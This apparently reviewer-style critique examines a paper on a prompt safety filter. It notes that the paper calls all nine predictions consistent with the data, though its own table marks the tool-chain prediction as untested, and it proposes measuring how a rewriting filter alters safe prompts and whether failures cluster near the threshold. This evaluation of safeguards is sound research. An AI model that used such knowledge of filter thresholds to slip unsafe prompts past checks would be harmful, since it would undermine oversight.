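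The paper reports that all nine of its qualitative predictions are consistent with the data, but its table lists the one about chains of tools as not directly tested. Several others, such as the prediction that unsafe prompts form extended regions, concern the shape of the score and do not involve a filter. A more informative experiment would run a rewriting filter on written prompts, measure how much it changes safe ones, and check whether the remaining failures lie near the threshold.
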